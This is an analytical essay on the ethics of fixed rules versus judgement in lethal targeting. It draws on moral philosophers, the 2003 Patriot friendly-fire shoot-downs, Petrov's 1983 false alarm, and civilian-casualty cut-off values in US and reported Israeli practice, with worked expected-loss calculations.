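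Nagel did not discuss funerals, and his principle applies to them less clearly than one might expect. A fighter with a rifle at a graveside is still a fighter, and firing a missile at him for that reason responds to the threat he poses. The principle would certainly forbid bombing a funeral to terrorise the mourners. It might also forbid killing a man's cousin who was not a fighter in order to draw the man's comrades to the grave. One could extend Nagel's argument by comparing burial with medical care, as a human need that an enemy should not exploit, but the comparison is imperfect because medics, unlike fighters at a funeral, do not usually return to the fighting afterwards.

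Nagel accepted that keeping to a constraint could have terrible consequences. He thought that a person might then face a choice in which every option was wrong. He did not regard this as a refutation of his view, since nothing guarantees that we will always have a decent option.

Richard Brandt replied in *Utilitarianism and the Rules of War* that firm rules could be justified on grounds other than Nagel's. He asked which rules rational and impartial people would choose for future wars if they did not know which side they would be on. He argued that they would choose the rules with the best expected long-run results, but that no state would obey a rule that kept it from using the force it needed to win a serious war. They would readily ban mistreating prisoners, because it brings very little military gain. For destruction that does bring some military gain, they would want a rule that compares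 the gain with the harm. Once the rules were chosen, soldiers should obey them without weighing the consequences again. Brandt thought that a rule utilitarian could agree with Nagel that some acts are forbidden in all circumstances.

Applying Brandt's method to cemeteries requires facts that nobody had in 2006. A ban on striking them spares the civilians at mixed funerals and lets fighters escape from funerals like the one the drone filmed, so its value depends on how common each kind of funeral is and how many attacks the escaped fighters later carry out. A ban would not have kept the United States from winning, so it falls within Brandt's limit. A side with drones gives up more under the ban than a side without them, but people who did not know which side they would be on could not object for that reason.

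R. M. Hare's *Rules of War and Moral Reasoning* replied to both. Hare separated two levels of moral thinking, which he later called intuitive and critical. People in battle are frightened and short of time, and they easily persuade themselves that their own case is special. They therefore need a few simple principles, so deeply trained that breaking them feels unthinkable. Hare thought those principles should be chosen in calmer moments, by considering the consequences for everyone affected. On this view, Nagel had described the first level accurately, including the horror a decent person feels at certain acts, but had no method for deciding which principles deserve that feeling. Hare was much closer to Brandt, but he thought the difference between judging acts and judging rules was smaller than it looked, because a rule can be as detailed as one likes. He justified simple rules by the weaknesses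 of the people who have to follow them.

A defender of Nagel would answer that Hare makes the wrongness of massacre depend on how people reason under pressure. If soldiers could calculate perfectly, Hare would have no objection in principle to their killing the children whenever doing so led to a better outcome. Hare accepted this but replied that real soldiers can never calculate perfectly. His reply is harder to rely on for machines, because their advocates promise to remove the fear, haste and self-interest that distort soldiers' reasoning.

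### A rule that both sides keep

George Mavrodes offered another explanation in *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975). He doubted that civilians are immune because they are innocent, since a conscript may hate the war he is fighting in and a civilian may have campaigned for it. Mavrodes suggested that the immunity rests on a convention, as the duty to drive on the right does. He imagined countries that settled their wars by single combat between champions. If they all followed that practice, it would be wrong for a country whose champion lost to send an army, though it is not wrong to send one where no such practice exists. Sparing civilians is a less ambitious way of limiting the harm done by war, and it creates real obligations as long as enough parties follow it.

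A convention of this kind may have protected funerals. Legal Insurrection's *Did Obama Just Commit A War Crime?* (2009), a blog post, called bombing an opponent's funeral a red line in most conflicts and gave Israel and Hezbollah as examples of enemies who respected it. The post responded to a report that American drones had struck the funeral procession of a Taliban leader in Pakistan, killing more than 65 fighters. The CIA ran the drone campaign there, so the strike doesn't show that the military had dropped its rule for Afghanistan.

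On Mavrodes's account, the reason for restraint is weaker when the enemy ignores the convention, as the Taliban plainly did by September 2006. The US military might still have followed it in the hope that others would, or because Afghans were watching how the two sides behaved. But its public defence was that it held itself to a higher standard than its enemies. That reason is closer to Nagel's view than to Mavrodes's, because it would apply even if nobody else ever spared a funeral.

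### Rule worship, and a decision copied across a fleet

J. J. C. Smart, an act utilitarian, had already attacked the view that Brandt defended. In *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956), he considered someone who keeps a rule despite knowing that breaking it will do more good. If the point of the rule was to prevent misery, he asked, how can it be right to obey when obedience causes misery? He called such obedience "rule-worship". The frustrated officers could have made much the same argument, since they believed that the rule protected people who were about to kill and that it did no good that day.

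Smart's charge of rule worship applies only when the agent has worked out the consequences and has complete faith that the calculation is impartial. He was happy for people to follow rules of thumb when they lack time or are likely to be biased. The officers did not know how many civilians were in the crowd or what the fighters would do next, so even by Smart's standard, obeying the rule was not clearly rule worship.

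The charge is even harder to make with machines. A programmer who never faces the crowd in the cemetery decides once whether, say, 500 drones will fire in such places, and every drone then does the same thing whenever its software receives the same inputs. For an act consequentialist, the act to judge is her decision, and its outcome is everything those drones do. To assess it, she must compare policies, as Brandt wanted the makers of rules to do. Some disagreement remains, because the rule consequentialist asks what would happen if armies generally adopted the policy, while the act consequentialist asks what difference this fleet will make, including how other armies respond. But the programmer has to choose a policy, even if she chooses to let each drone calculate the consequences.

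Smart could reply that she should add an exception for every case in which firing would do more good. In *Forms and Limits of Utilitarianism* (1965), David Lyons argued that a rule amended in this way requires the same acts as act utilitarianism. A machine's rule can't be amended that far, because an exception can refer only to what the machine can detect. Adding "unless everyone present is a fighter" does not help a drone that can't tell fighters from civilians.

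Copying a program can also make errors happen together. If a hundred officers each misjudge a fifth of their cases, they will mostly do so on different occasions and for different reasons, whereas a hundred copies of one program share its flaws. If the program misinterprets rows of standing people, for instance, it may make the same mistake at every funeral until someone notices. This could happen even if the officers and the copies made the same number of errors on average.

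### When a fallible judge beats a flat ban

How good would a machine's judgement have to be to save more lives than a ban? Suppose that a fleet will have 100 opportunities to strike near protected sites such as cemeteries and clinics. Ten of these strikes would each save 20 more people than they kill. The other 90 would each kill 5 more people than they save. A flat ban rules out all 100 strikes, so it serves as the baseline of zero.

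A machine that judges both kinds correctly 80% of the time makes 8 of the 10 good strikes, which saves 160 lives. It also makes 18 of the 90 bad ones, which takes 90 lives. It therefore saves a net 70 lives compared with the ban, even though more than two thirds of its strikes are mistakes.

If each bad strike takes 15 lives instead of 5, the same machine still saves 160 lives but loses 270, which is 110 worse than the ban. The break-even point is 160 divided by 18, or about 8.9 lives lost per bad strike. To match the ban, a machine needs to be right about 69% of the time if bad strikes take 5 lives each, and about 87% of the time if they take 15.

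The designer can also make the machine fire only when it is surer. Suppose it then makes half of the good strikes but only 5% of the bad ones, which gives an average of 4.5.

| Policy | Net lives saved if a bad strike costs 5 | Net lives saved if a bad strike costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat ban | 0 | 0 |
| Strike every time | −250 | −1,150 |
| Machine right 80% of the time | +70 | −110 |
| Cautious machine | +77.5 | +32.5 |
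| Perfect judgement | +200 | +200 |

The cautious machine does better than the ban in both columns. A fallible machine that does worse than a ban might therefore do better with a stricter threshold, so its poor result is not yet a reason to prefer the ban. This helps the case for judgement only if people know the figures, and some would be very hard to obtain. If a machine gets 90 of 100 realistic test cases right, its true accuracy could easily be anywhere between about 83% and 94%, a range that includes the 87% it needs when a bad strike leads to 15 deaths. The test cases would also have to resemble the ones the fleet will meet, and someone would have to know the right answer to each. After a real strike, nobody can observe how many people the dead fighters would have killed.

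The figures for the ban are also uncertain. They are based on the same 100 opportunities under every policy, but enemies who learn of a ban may gather at protected sites on purpose. A ban may also save lives that the table leaves out, if sparing funerals makes villagers less willing to join the enemy. Someone who agrees with Nagel will object to the whole calculation where the bad strikes kill people who should never have been targets, because saving more lives elsewhere does not make those killings permissible.

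A ban also has the advantage in predictability, as the flat rule about clinics did. (Ronald Arkin's group later used a simulated version of the 2006 incident to test software that enforces such limits.)

### MacIntosh's case for automatic compliance

A machine that keeps to a rule might also be valuable for reasons other than the number of lives it saves. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Nature of Law and Morality* (2016), Duncan MacIntosh, a philosopher at Dalhousie University in Canada, claims that respect for the rule of law requires armies and states to automate it as far as they can. MacIntosh takes the aim of the rule of law to be that people should live by principles applied impartially for everyone's benefit. Human officials are biased, weak-willed and easily tired, and they can't work out everything their principles imply. Machines could apply the law without these failings.

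The people who write the programs are no less biased, but MacIntosh answers that they can take their time, away from the pressure of events, while colleagues check the work, overseers look for bias and groups with other views have their say. This splits Hare's two levels of moral thinking between designers, who think critically, and the machine, which follows fixed habits. MacIntosh adds that law already works in layers, with legislators deciding what police officers carry out, so no single machine has to master all of morality.

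He gives the example of a government that wants to help one side in a civil war but fears its allies would use donated weapons for revenge. Autonomous weapons programmed by the government itself might win the war without massacres. The example is well chosen because the danger in it is that people will break a sound rule.

The officers disliked the rule but obeyed it. A machine would also have held fire, so automation would not have improved the outcome. The difficult part was establishing that the men were in a cemetery and were probably holding a funeral, and that required watching them for a long time. MacIntosh says that perception is the hardest task for machines, and that a machine general would be easier to build than a machine soldier. Under his proposal, "WebGeneral", platoon leaders would enter their assessments of the target's importance and the risk to civilians, and the system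 would authorise or refuse the mission, so its decisions could be no better than those assessments.

MacIntosh also raises an objection to his own view. He contrasts a "rote" conception of law, in which clear rules are applied literally, with a "deliberation" conception, in which people continue to argue about what ambiguous rules require. Only the first looks fully automatable. He concedes that even on the rote conception, understanding law includes knowing that one should sometimes break it, so a machine that obeyed blindly would not fully understand law. This concession weakens his case considerably, because a machine able to decide when to disobey would need some of the moral judgement that automation was supposed to make unnecessary, and its users could no longer be certain that it would comply.

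He argues that when rules are ambiguous, the law only has to be good enough. Where several readings are defensible, a machine could choose one at random and argue for it from past cases. That may be tolerable in a court that publishes its reasons and allows appeals, but a weapon that did this could treat two identical crowds differently because of a random number. Treating like cases alike is one of the values of the rule of law. A programmer could have the whole fleet adopt the same reading, but someone would have to choose it, and the designers would then have the same argument about what the law requires.

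The checks that MacIntosh relies on also work only if people know what the rules are. In 2006 the coalition refused to discuss its rules of engagement, so citizens and outside groups could not have reviewed a program that contained them. They could debate the cemetery rule only because NBC published the photograph and an officer complained. MacIntosh wants such complaints. In his account, people at the lower levels of a legal system test its rules when they report that a law is not working, much as data test a theory. A drone that held fire over the same cemetery would not make such a complaint. Its operators would learn which strikes the rule had prevented only if the designers had programmed the drone to record them and someone read the record.

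## Two false alarms: the Patriot batteries of 2003 and the Soviet warning of 1983

Unlike the rule about cemeteries, which kept a crew from firing, the rules US Army air defence crews worked under during the 2003 invasion of Iraq led them to fire. They twice shot down friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Both times the soldiers thought they were shooting at a missile. Twenty years earlier, a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had received a far more serious missile warning and told his superiors that it was false.

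### How a Patriot battery classified what its radar saw

Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects in the air by radar and launches interceptor missiles at them. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, Patriot's task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which climb steeply and then fall on their targets. A battery could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

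The computer compared each object's flight with stored descriptions of missiles. It also took account of whether the object answered the battery's identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, to which friendly aircraft return a coded reply. A friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment gives no reply, just like an enemy missile.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who studied the shoot-downs, explains that the Patriot system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the launch, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The Army used automatic mode against ballistic missiles because they arrive too quickly for people to manage each step (Hawley, *Patriot Wars*, 2017). A battery in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon, even when soldiers are watching the screen.

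### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, two British Tornado jets were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into what happened to the second jet:

1. The pilot began his descent from about 18,000 feet. This flight path matched the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world.
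2. A symbol on the battery's display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the crew.
3. The battery sent an IFF challenge and got no reply.
4. The track now met every criterion, and the rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator instantly.

The crew could check very little. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit, although ground staff had tested the equipment before the flight. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's computer, and a power failure might have prevented the Tornado from replying to that code too. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and couldn't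 see the wider air picture.

The RAF inquiry estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different parts of the same event. The inquiry also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. US Central Command, which ran the war, found no negligence and said the crew had followed existing procedures (American Forces Press Service, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004).

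### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted an extra check before any launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so none could fire until someone returned it to ready.

On 2 April, two US Navy F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier past Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to its command centre, which also classified the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, reported a missile and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The reports seemed to corroborate each other, and everyone involved became "increasingly confident" that the threat was real. Two interceptors then destroyed one of the jets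 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts differ on who decided to fire. According to the Post's report, the command centre ordered the launch. Hawley says that the officer in charge there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a rewritten copy of a news report, quotes wording from the investigation that fits Hawley's version better. It describes the centre ordering the battery "to launch status" and soldiers violating the procedures for doing so.

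Hawley also disputes that the computer mistook the jet for a missile. In his account, electromagnetic interference created a false missile track, and the interceptor, which searches for its target with its own seeker as it gets close, found the F/A-18 instead. If he is right, the agreement between the two batteries may have been very weak evidence of a missile, because the same interference could have misled both.

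### Petrov and the five missiles

Scharre opens *Army of None* just after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system called Oko reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The Soviet Union was on alert for American retaliation because its forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people. Petrov, the duty officer at the command centre that received the warnings, had to tell his superiors whether an attack was under way, and they would decide how to respond. He reported a malfunction. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flare of rocket engines.

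In 1999 Petrov explained his decision to the journalist David Hoffman by saying that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He had learned to expect a massive first strike. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut". In 2013 he told the BBC that the clarity of the alert had made him suspicious, because he doubted that a real warning could have passed the system's nearly thirty checks in those conditions. Operators who were looking for missiles had seen none, but the protocol required him to rely on the computer.

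Nearly all of this is doubt about the evidence. Five launches would have been a strange way to begin a nuclear war, but a report of five was quite consistent with a faulty satellite. The Patriot crews could have similarly asked whether Iraq was likely to be firing anti-radiation missiles at them, but their training had not prepared them to. Even with these doubts, Petrov put the chance of a false alarm at only about fifty-fifty. At those odds, someone with no view about which mistake would be worse would have had no reason to report a false alarm rather than an attack.

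Petrov's success is weak evidence that human judgement is reliable. A real attack might have begun with a few missiles aimed at Soviet command posts, and the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss it. He believed that other officers on his shift, who unlike him had only a military education, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the Soviet response that night depended on who was on duty.

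### When a shot is worth the risk

A simple calculation shows how the probability of an attack and the cost of each mistake combine. Let *p* be the probability that an object is hostile, *F* the loss if the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, and *M* the loss if they let a real threat through. Suppose for now that a shot always hits. Firing then does harm only if the object is friendly, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*)*F*. Holding fire does harm only if the object is hostile, so its expected loss is *pM*. Firing is better when

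(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a wrongful shot would kill a crew of two and a missile let through would kill ten soldiers, the threshold is 2/12, or about 0.17. The crew should then fire at an object that is probably friendly, as long as the probability that it is a missile is above 0.17. If a wrongful shot would kill ten people, the threshold rises to 0.5, and if it would kill 990, as when several full airliners might be in the way, it rises to 0.99. With *M* fixed, the threshold approaches 1 as *F* grows but never reaches it. Interceptors that sometimes miss don't change the threshold, provided they miss missiles and aircraft equally often.

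Under the formula, silence was the better choice at even odds only if a false report would have been worse than a missed attack. This is very plausible, because a false report might have led Soviet leaders to start a nuclear war, though they could also have rejected it. If the attack had been real, ground radars would have detected the missiles some minutes later, and retaliating sooner would not have saved the people the missiles were about to hit. A strategist might set *M* higher because slow warnings weaken deterrence, but it would have to exceed the expected harm from an accidental nuclear war to reverse the result. Petrov explained his decision by the evidence, but at even odds it makes sense only if the consequences counted too, whether or not he consciously weighed them.

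The formula also leaves out the option of waiting. Suppose a Patriot crew thinks an object is equally likely to be a missile that would kill ten people or a friendly jet with two aboard. Firing at once has an expected loss of 1 death, and never firing has one of 5. If the crew waits twenty seconds, they will recognise nine friendly jets out of ten but will be too late to stop one missile in ten. The expected loss is then 0.6, with 0.5 from missiles and 0.1 from shooting down jets they still fail to recognise. Waiting is therefore best, even though *p* is three times the threshold for firing. If the missile would kill a hundred people, the crew should fire at once, because waiting would raise the expected loss from 1 to 5.1.

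### Four thousand friendly aircraft for each missile

The most important number in the formula, *p*, is easy to confuse with the accuracy of the alarm. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition sorties and nine engagements of ballistic missiles in the thirty days of the war, and described this as a ratio of 4,000 to 1. (The exact figure is closer to 4,600.) Imagine a system that detects 99% of missiles and raises a false alarm for only 1% of friendly aircraft. For each missile, it will correctly raise about one alarm, and it will wrongly raise 40 for the 4,000 friendly aircraft. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

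0.99 / (0.99 + 40) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4%. This is far below the threshold of 0.17, so a crew that shot at every alarm would do more harm than one that never fired. To reach the threshold, the system would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.12%, or one friendly aircraft in 800.

The exact ratio makes little difference to the chance that an alarm is right. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a Central Command spokeswoman as saying that Patriot crews had not fired at another six Iraqi missiles. Including them lowers the ratio to about 2,700 to 1 and raises the chance to only 3.5%.

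A second alarm from a system this accurate would raise the probability of a missile from 2.4% to about 71% if it were independent of the first. If whatever fooled the first system was certain to fool the second as well, the probability would stay at 2.4%. The people who shot down the F/A-18 treated the second report as strong confirmation, but if Hawley's account of the interference is right, it may have been close to worthless.

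The real Patriot was much better than this imaginary system. A 1% false-alarm rate would have produced 410 false alarms over the war if each sortie had come within range once. Nine of the American batteries' eleven engagements, or about 82%, were against real missiles. That is well above 0.17, and if each missile would have killed ten people, the batteries saved many more lives than they took. But this figure counts only the occasions when they fired, and it combines two kinds of alarm. Nine of the ten shots at supposed ballistic missiles were right. The only shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile hit the Tornado, and Central Command's list of what Iraq had fired, as quoted by Arms Control Today, includes no anti-radiation missiles. One case is too few to establish an error rate, but the crew had much less reason to believe an alarm for an anti-radiation missile than one for a ballistic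 missile.

### Rules from a different war

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley learned this from an engineer at the company that built Patriot. Once Safeguard had permission to begin, its computer ran the battle. This made sense because few friendly aircraft, if any, would be at the edge of space, so *p* would be high. A missed warhead could also destroy a city, so the threshold would be very low. Firing so readily was much harder to justify over Kuwait, where most of the objects in the air were friendly and a missed missile would do far less damage.

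Hawley calls Patriot's algorithms "brittle", meaning that they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army knew about the danger, and when it introduced Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. It changed this policy after the 1991 Gulf War, when Patriot seemed to do well against Iraqi Scud missiles, though later analyses disputed how many it had hit. Tests had also shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that developers never fully corrected the problem and that the Army did not train crews to expect it.

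The classification rule left out most of what the calculation requires. It treated the lack of an IFF reply as a sign of a missile, however many friendly aircraft had faulty equipment. If one friendly aircraft in a hundred failed to reply, there would be 40 friendly aircraft not replying for each missile. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly" and that training exercises had already shown this. The rule also did not require more certainty when the battery had lost contact with headquarters, or weigh the risk of waiting against what the crew might learn.

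Patriot crews did consider consequences in one respect. They left those six Iraqi missiles alone because of where the system predicted they would land. A missile heading for empty desert threatens nobody, so *M* is close to zero and there is no reason to risk a shot.

To extend this to every engagement, a weapon would need a realistic estimate of *p*, based on flight plans, local air traffic, the enemy's arsenal and the failure rate of friendly IFF. It would also need to know who might be aboard the object and what lay in its path, how quickly better information would arrive, and whether two reports came from independent sources. Somebody in the coalition had much of this information, but the battery that shot down the Tornado did not. The RAF inquiry found that the planners who set the jet's route home had not taken the positions of the Patriot batteries into account. A machine that weighed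 consequences from inside that battery would have had the same gaps, although its designers could have made it demand more certainty when information was missing. (Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a software design for armed robots, also makes the use of force depend on a threshold of certainty.)

Better fixed rules might have saved the Tornado too. The RAF inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. Someone would have had to reconsider the rule before taking it to a different war, but the machine would not have had to weigh anything. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force instead adopted something close to a ban, denying Patriot units any authority to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to get permission, so this effectively took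 Patriot out of the war. By luck, no more ballistic missiles came, so the ban did no harm.

### Whether a person would catch the error

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and US policy on autonomous weapons likewise relies on human judgement over the use of force. Hawley thinks this is difficult because people are very poor at watching a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in when it is wrong. The general who asked for his study described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In Hawley's view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, because soldiers who have learned to trust the computer "without question" delay its decisions but add very little judgement.

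People who make the whole decision themselves also shoot at their own side. In a third incident in 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after its radar locked on to him. He damaged the battery, but nobody was hurt. Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* quotes Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, as saying the pilot did the right thing. In 2026 Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack, according to Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets*. All six crew members survived. Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the missiles came from a Kuwaiti fighter, not a ground battery.

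Training can help, at least with the errors that trainers foresee. The Army now teaches crews to question Patriot's classifications and has added incidents like those of 2003 to their exercises. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar shoot-downs still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. He still supports automatic operation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, because operators who tried to check every track would be overwhelmed. Most of the tracks would then be hostile and any delay could do great harm, much as Safeguard's designers had assumed. An engineer could write software that switched to automatic mode only during such an attack, but the software would have to recognise the attack from radar tracks, some of which might be false, like the one near Karbala.

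## Civilian-casualty limits in US and Israeli targeting

Armed forces have sometimes set a limit in advance on the expected civilian deaths from an air strike, above which an officer may not strike or must ask a superior. The US military called this limit the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. The Israeli military reportedly used similar limits in Gaza from October 2023, partly in combination with Lavender, a computer system that marked men as suspected militants. People approved the strikes in both militaries, so these cases are evidence about numerical rules rather than autonomous weapons. But a programmer could easily give a weapon such a rule, since applying it only requires comparing the expected deaths with the limit.

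### How US analysts estimate civilian casualties

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) describes the American method in detail. The Pentagon has since replaced this instruction, but its targeting school still teaches five levels of analysis. In the 2015 version they worked roughly as follows:

1. The analyst confirms that someone has positively identified the target and that the rules of engagement allow an attack on it. She then draws a hazard area around it, with a radius that covers almost any non-nuclear weapon in the US arsenal.
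2. If civilians or protected buildings lie inside that area, she redraws it for precision-guided weapons only.
3. If they are still inside, she redraws it for a particular warhead and fuse.
4. If that does not help, she considers how well the nearby buildings would withstand the blast. At this level bombs must generally explode underground or inside the target, so that earth or walls absorb the fragments.
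5. If the weapon would still reach civilians, she estimates the number of casualties.

The analysis stops with a "low" estimate as soon as the hazard area is clear. Even then, at the first three levels, a person standing unprotected just outside the area may have almost a 10% chance of a serious wound.

At the fifth level, the analyst applies a formula to each building or open space that the weapon would affect:

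casualties = (affected area in square feet / 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

A building's casualty factor is 1 if any part of it lies within the inner half of the hazard radius, and 0.25 if only the outer half reaches it. Suppose a block of flats has 20,000 square feet of floor, a quarter of which lies within the radius, and holds 8 people per 1,000 square feet at night and 4 by day. If the inner half touches the block, the estimate is 5 × 8 × 1 = 40 casualties at night and 20 by day. An estimate equal to the cut-off passes, so with a cut-off of 20 the military may bomb by day but not at night. If planners move the aimpoint slightly, so that only the outer half reaches the block, the estimates fall to 10 and 5. A shift of a metre could therefore cut the estimate by three quarters while hardly changing the danger to the residents.

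The president or the secretary of defense set the cut-off in the rules of engagement for each operation, and regional commanders could set their own if neither had done so. A strike could still go ahead if the estimate exceeded the cut-off at every time of day, but it needed approval from the secretary or the president, unless they had delegated that authority.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff warned commanders not to treat the estimates as "ground truth". The method leaves out passers-by nobody could predict, weapons that malfunction, and secondary explosions, such as when a bomb sets off stored ammunition. According to a footnote, most incidents of collateral damage result from misidentifying the target, which a casualty formula cannot correct.

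### From a missed chance in 2001 to the end of the cut-off

Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force colonel, told Defense Daily in 2021 how the US practice of setting civilian-casualty limits began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed Predator drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar getting into his car. A lawyer at US Central Command forbade the strike because four people near him might have been civilians. Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away, and a few months later Central Command held a conference to agree on limits in advance. If the limit was six and four bystanders were present, a general could then order the strike without first having to persuade the lawyers.

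Gersten was on the losing side of that argument, so his account is hardly neutral. If it is accurate, commanders wanted the limit at least as much for the strikes it allowed as for those it prevented.

The US civilian-casualty limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Under President Obama it was zero for most targets, though Gersten says it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. Military Times (2016) explained that a value of zero meant the military could hit the target with no chance of killing civilians, but the method could establish only that the estimated number of deaths was zero. Defense Daily dates the relaxation of the zero limit to the end of 2016, but Military Times had already reported looser rules for the war against Islamic State (ISIS) in April of that year.

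The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman said that it "did not find them to be either effective or useful". The Joint Targeting School's *Collateral Damage Estimation Qualification Course Syllabus* (2026) teaches casualty estimation under the current instruction, which dates from July 2024, and does not mention a cut-off. Secret orders for a particular campaign could still set a limit that a course outline would not reveal.

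Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter who now advises a civilian protection group, said in 2021 that a wider programme covering training, planning, investigations and compensation had replaced the cut-off. That programme is now much weaker. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had made progress on the action plan it adopted in 2022, but The Intercept's *Internal Pentagon Report Reveals Hegseth Is Willfully Putting Civilians in Danger* (2026) reports that the inspector general also found the Pentagon had not fully implemented any of the required measures. The Intercept (2026) also reports that the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and that officials were developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments.

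### The limits reported in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of Lavender. The system reportedly looked for signs such as patterns of communication, names and nicknames, and devices that militants had once used. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, notes that civilians can also match such signs by coincidence. Four sources, whose accounts Firstpost relays, said Lavender had at one stage listed up to 37,000 men.

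Two sources told Abraham that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for every junior Hamas operative whom Lavender marked. Previously it had allowed none in attacks on low-ranking militants. On several occasions it also authorised the killing of more than 100 civilians in an attack on a single battalion or brigade commander, according to the copy of the investigation in the AI Incident Database. One source said that he and his colleagues normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). The investigation put Lavender's error rate at 10%.

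The New York Times investigation *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024) drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It traced the looser rules to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023, hours after Hamas-led gunmen began the attack that killed about 1,200 people in Israel. The order let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. According to Nukta's summary of the findings, officers could now bomb ordinary fighters at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of waiting until the men were alone outside. Officers reportedly judged the risk with a "crude statistical model". According to Country News, the military also dropped a limit on how many civilians its strikes could endanger in a day, and its high command approved a few strikes that it knew would put as many as 100 at risk.

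The Israeli military said that Lavender's output was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It told the New York Times that it had changed its rules of engagement but had consistently used lawful means and methods, and that Hamas operates from among civilians (The Forward). The military has thus confirmed that the rules changed, but the numbers come from the journalists' sources. Both investigations give a figure of about 20, but Abraham's sources linked it to junior operatives, while the Times described a wide range of military targets.

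Two Israeli attacks on the same senior commander of Palestinian Islamic Jihad show how much the rules could matter. In 2014 he escaped after receiving a warning intended to protect civilians. In 2023 Israel struck without warning and killed him along with 20 members of his extended family, including a baby.

People may have made the decisions, as the military claims, even in the reported 20 seconds, but nobody can weigh civilian deaths against military advantage in that time. An officer who checks only that the target is male is relying on whoever set the casualty limit to have weighed them already, and that person knew nothing about the particular house.

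### Why a limit is not proportionality

Proportionality weighs civilian harm against military advantage, whereas a cut-off sets a ceiling on the harm and ignores the advantage.

Suppose the limit is 20 civilian deaths. An officer wants to bomb a house to kill a lookout whom the enemy will replace within a day. She expects 19 civilians to die, so the strike is allowed. Another officer has found a rocket crew whose next salvo would kill 200 people, and he expects 21 civilians to die if he hits it. Depending on the rule, he must either call off the strike or ask a superior to approve it. An act consequentialist would forbid the first strike, which kills 19 civilians for almost nothing, and allow the second, which saves 179 more people than it kills. A lawyer applying proportionality would very probably do the same. Referral does less harm than refusal, but only if the superior answers before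 the rockets are launched.

Under the US method, a strike could be below the cut-off and still be unlawful, because the method's last question covered both whether the harm would be excessive and whether the rules of engagement required a more senior decision.

Limits that vary by target take some account of military advantage. An army that accepts 20 civilian deaths for a junior fighter and 100 for a brigade commander, for example, is using rank to measure that advantage. (Ronald Arkin's design for armed robots uses a table that links the harm allowed to the importance of the target.) But rank is a poor guide, because the law concerns the advantage expected from the particular attack. Attacking a junior fighter who is about to launch a rocket at a town offers more advantage than attacking one of the same rank who is asleep at home.

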